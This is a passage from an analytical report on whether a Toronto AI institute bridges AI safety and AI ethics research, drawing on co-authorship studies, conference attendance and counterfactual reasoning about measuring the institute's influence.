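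Four of the ten papers cover both risk and ethics, three cover only ethics, one covers only risk, and two cover neither. Scientists wrote five of the ten with scholars of law or the humanities, which is roughly what the gift agreement rewards. Only two of those five, the paper in *Science* and the survey of legal alignment, cover both risk and ethics, so the donors' measure would include three papers that don't connect the two subjects and leave out two that do.

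Joint scholarship must cover both subjects and have authors from both kinds of research. *Regulatory Markets* has two authors, neither of whom is mainly an ethics researcher, and risk researchers wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Of the four papers, the survey of legal alignment has the best claim to being joint scholarship, but it has the weakest connection with the institute.

Affiliations are an unreliable guide to the institute's part in a paper. A search for the institute's name would find the berry experiment and the paper in *Science* but miss the legal alignment survey, which a search for its members would lead someone to count as the institute's work because Hadfield's name is on it.

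These counts can't be turned into a rate for the whole institute. Even if the ten works were a random sample, four in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent. The selection also favours works that might connect the two subjects, so the true rate is probably much lower than four in ten.

### Separate conferences

Most of the institute's members present their work to colleagues in their own fields. The Society for Social Studies of Science, whose members study how societies shape science and technology, met in Toronto from 7 to 10 October 2026. The theme was "TechnoPower", and the organisers started from the view that technology is not neutral, according to the society's *Call for Paper Abstracts, Closed Panels, Making & Doing Sessions, Roundtables* (2026). The institute announced that 22 of its members would present there in nearly 30 sessions, on subjects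 including labour, care, surveillance, data justice and the political economy of AI.

Three months earlier, 21 members had contributed to papers at ICML in Seoul, on subjects including machine-learning theory, AI safety, clinical AI and legal compliance. The almost equal numbers show that the institute has active members in both research communities, but not whether anyone belongs to both. The October meeting was also unusually convenient for Toronto scholars, so turnout may have been higher than in other years.

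A scholar of care work could contribute to McIlraith's research on considerate agents. A robot that lifts a patient quickly but leaves the bed in the wrong position completes its own task and makes the nurse's harder. The nurse knows which of these side effects matter, and a computer scientist knows how to include them in the robot's reward. The care scholar and the computer scientist are unlikely to meet if one is at a session on care in Toronto and the other is at a machine-learning conference in Seoul.

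FAccT is the most promising place for such meetings. The institute lists alignment, privacy, responsible AI and algorithmic governance among the subjects of its members' 13 papers there. Alignment is an unusual subject for that conference, according to the figures for the wider field.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, research lead Michael Inzlicht brought together psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists at The Human Variable to discuss what AI and the human mind can reveal about each other. McIlraith chairs the international committee that guides AI100, a study of AI and its effects on society that is meant to last a hundred years. A study that broad almost has to cover both risk and ethics, but it is an international project, not the institute's own.

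### The divide in the wider field

Researchers elsewhere also rarely combine the two subjects. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship at 12 conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI safety and ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, although the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences were not yet available. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers mainly about other subjects. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

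A paper counted as pure safety if it contained terms from the safety list only, as pure ethics if it contained terms from the ethics list only, and as mixed otherwise.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Fewer than one in ten papers combined fields, but half of the regular authors published in more than one. McIlraith's group shows a similar pattern, with members working on safety in one paper and fairness in another.

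Roytburg and Miller's best-known figure is that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links are between authors from the same side. The figure for safety authors alone is 73.5 per cent, and for ethics authors 68.2 per cent. These three percentages are consistent if the calculation assigned every mixed author to one side. Out of 1,000 links, about 469 would then connect two safety authors, 362 two ethics authors, and 169 one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would have connected the two sides.

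Part of this gap comes from how authors are labelled. An author's label depends on the terms in their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors. Shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from sharing a paper, so the real network would look more divided than the shuffled ones even if authors had no preference for their own side.

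Their other results show a smaller divide. Chains of at most five co-authorships connect 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent in networks with shuffled labels. But they connect only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers are further from each other than from safety researchers. When the limit is seven co-authorships, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs from the same field is no longer statistically significant.

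Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the two fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors are on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. When the field labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9 per cent, so most of this dependence comes from the structure of the whole network, in which a few prolific authors connect almost everybody.

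#### What counts as safety

The results also depend on what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller's safety terms include robustness and explainability, which also matter for ordinary software. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) limited safety to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put general work on reliability and explanation in a separate class. The two studies largely agreed on which papers were about ethics.

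Silva had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, overtaking ethics papers, which stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the study's three ethics conferences, which include FAccT, while about two thirds of the ethics papers appeared at conferences on machine learning and language technology. Many ethics researchers therefore already publish at conferences where they can meet safety researchers, who would have to go somewhere new to attend the ethics conferences.

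Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about catastrophic risk in a strict sense, meaning controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Many others, such as those on interpretability, could also help prevent a catastrophe, but a researcher looking for work that joins catastrophic risk and ethics has few papers to search.

Silva put each paper in a single class, so the study can't count papers that belong equally to safety and ethics. But Silva found that 8.8 per cent of safety papers used the vocabulary of ethics, and that 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. The models processed only abstracts, so they missed anything that authors discussed only later in a paper. Still, authors use the abstract for what they think is most important, so the difference is informative.

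None of the safety papers mentioned Black communities in its abstract, but several papers in the ethics class found that safety measures harm Black people because methods for removing toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. This would be a good subject for a joint study, in which one researcher measures how many dangerous requests a filter stops and another measures how often it blocks harmless messages in different dialects. Vold is well placed to lead it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, her laboratory works on alignment and she co-leads a partnership on racism in AI systems.

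Roytburg and Miller similarly propose a shared test in which a model must both resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat groups fairly. They also want conferences to have joint tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. Like the gift agreement's target, these tracks would mix disciplines without necessarily mixing work on risk with work on ethics.

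The figure of four works out of ten at the institute can't be fairly compared with the 9.5 per cent of mixed papers in the field, because the first comes from a selection that favours works on both subjects and the second from a search for terms in thousands of papers. A fair comparison would require classifying every paper by the institute's members at the same 12 conferences, using the same method.

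### Why a high rate would not prove influence

If that comparison showed the institute's members writing far more joint papers than other researchers, the reason might be that the institute recruited people who would have written them anyway. It says it chose its first research leads partly for their enthusiasm for working across disciplines. Some of their collaborations also began before the institute existed. For example, Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell published together on contracts and silly rules in 2018.

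Comparing with the baseline year wouldn't solve the problem, because the whole field has grown since 2018–19. Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. With so many more people working on safety, the number of joint papers in Toronto would probably have grown even without the institute.

In an invented example, joint papers by members rise from 2 in every 100 to 6, while those by similar researchers elsewhere rise from 1 to 3. Both rates tripled, so the institute may have had no effect. But the members' rate rose by 4 percentage points and the others' by only 2, so the institute might deserve credit for the difference. Which reading is right depends on how the members' rate would have grown without the institute, which nobody observed. A comparison group within the university would help, but the institute's members come from more than 65 faculties and departments, so many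 of the Toronto researchers most interested in joint work have probably joined already.

The fellowships offer a better test. The institute could compare applicants who narrowly won one with applicants who narrowly missed, since the two groups should be similar in ability and interests, and count how many in each group later wrote a joint paper. The numbers may be too small, though. If 4 of 100 unsuccessful applicants and 8 of 100 fellows wrote one, the fellows' rate would be twice as high, but a difference of four people could easily be due to chance.

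Co-authorship can also miss the institute's influence. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't measure what researchers learn from each other's work without writing together. A safety researcher might hear a talk on dialects at the institute, change how she tests her filter, and publish the result alone. The simplest way to find such cases is to ask authors where their ideas and co-authors came from. Vold used some of her institute fellowship to apply for the flourishing project's grant, which already gives part of the answer for that project.
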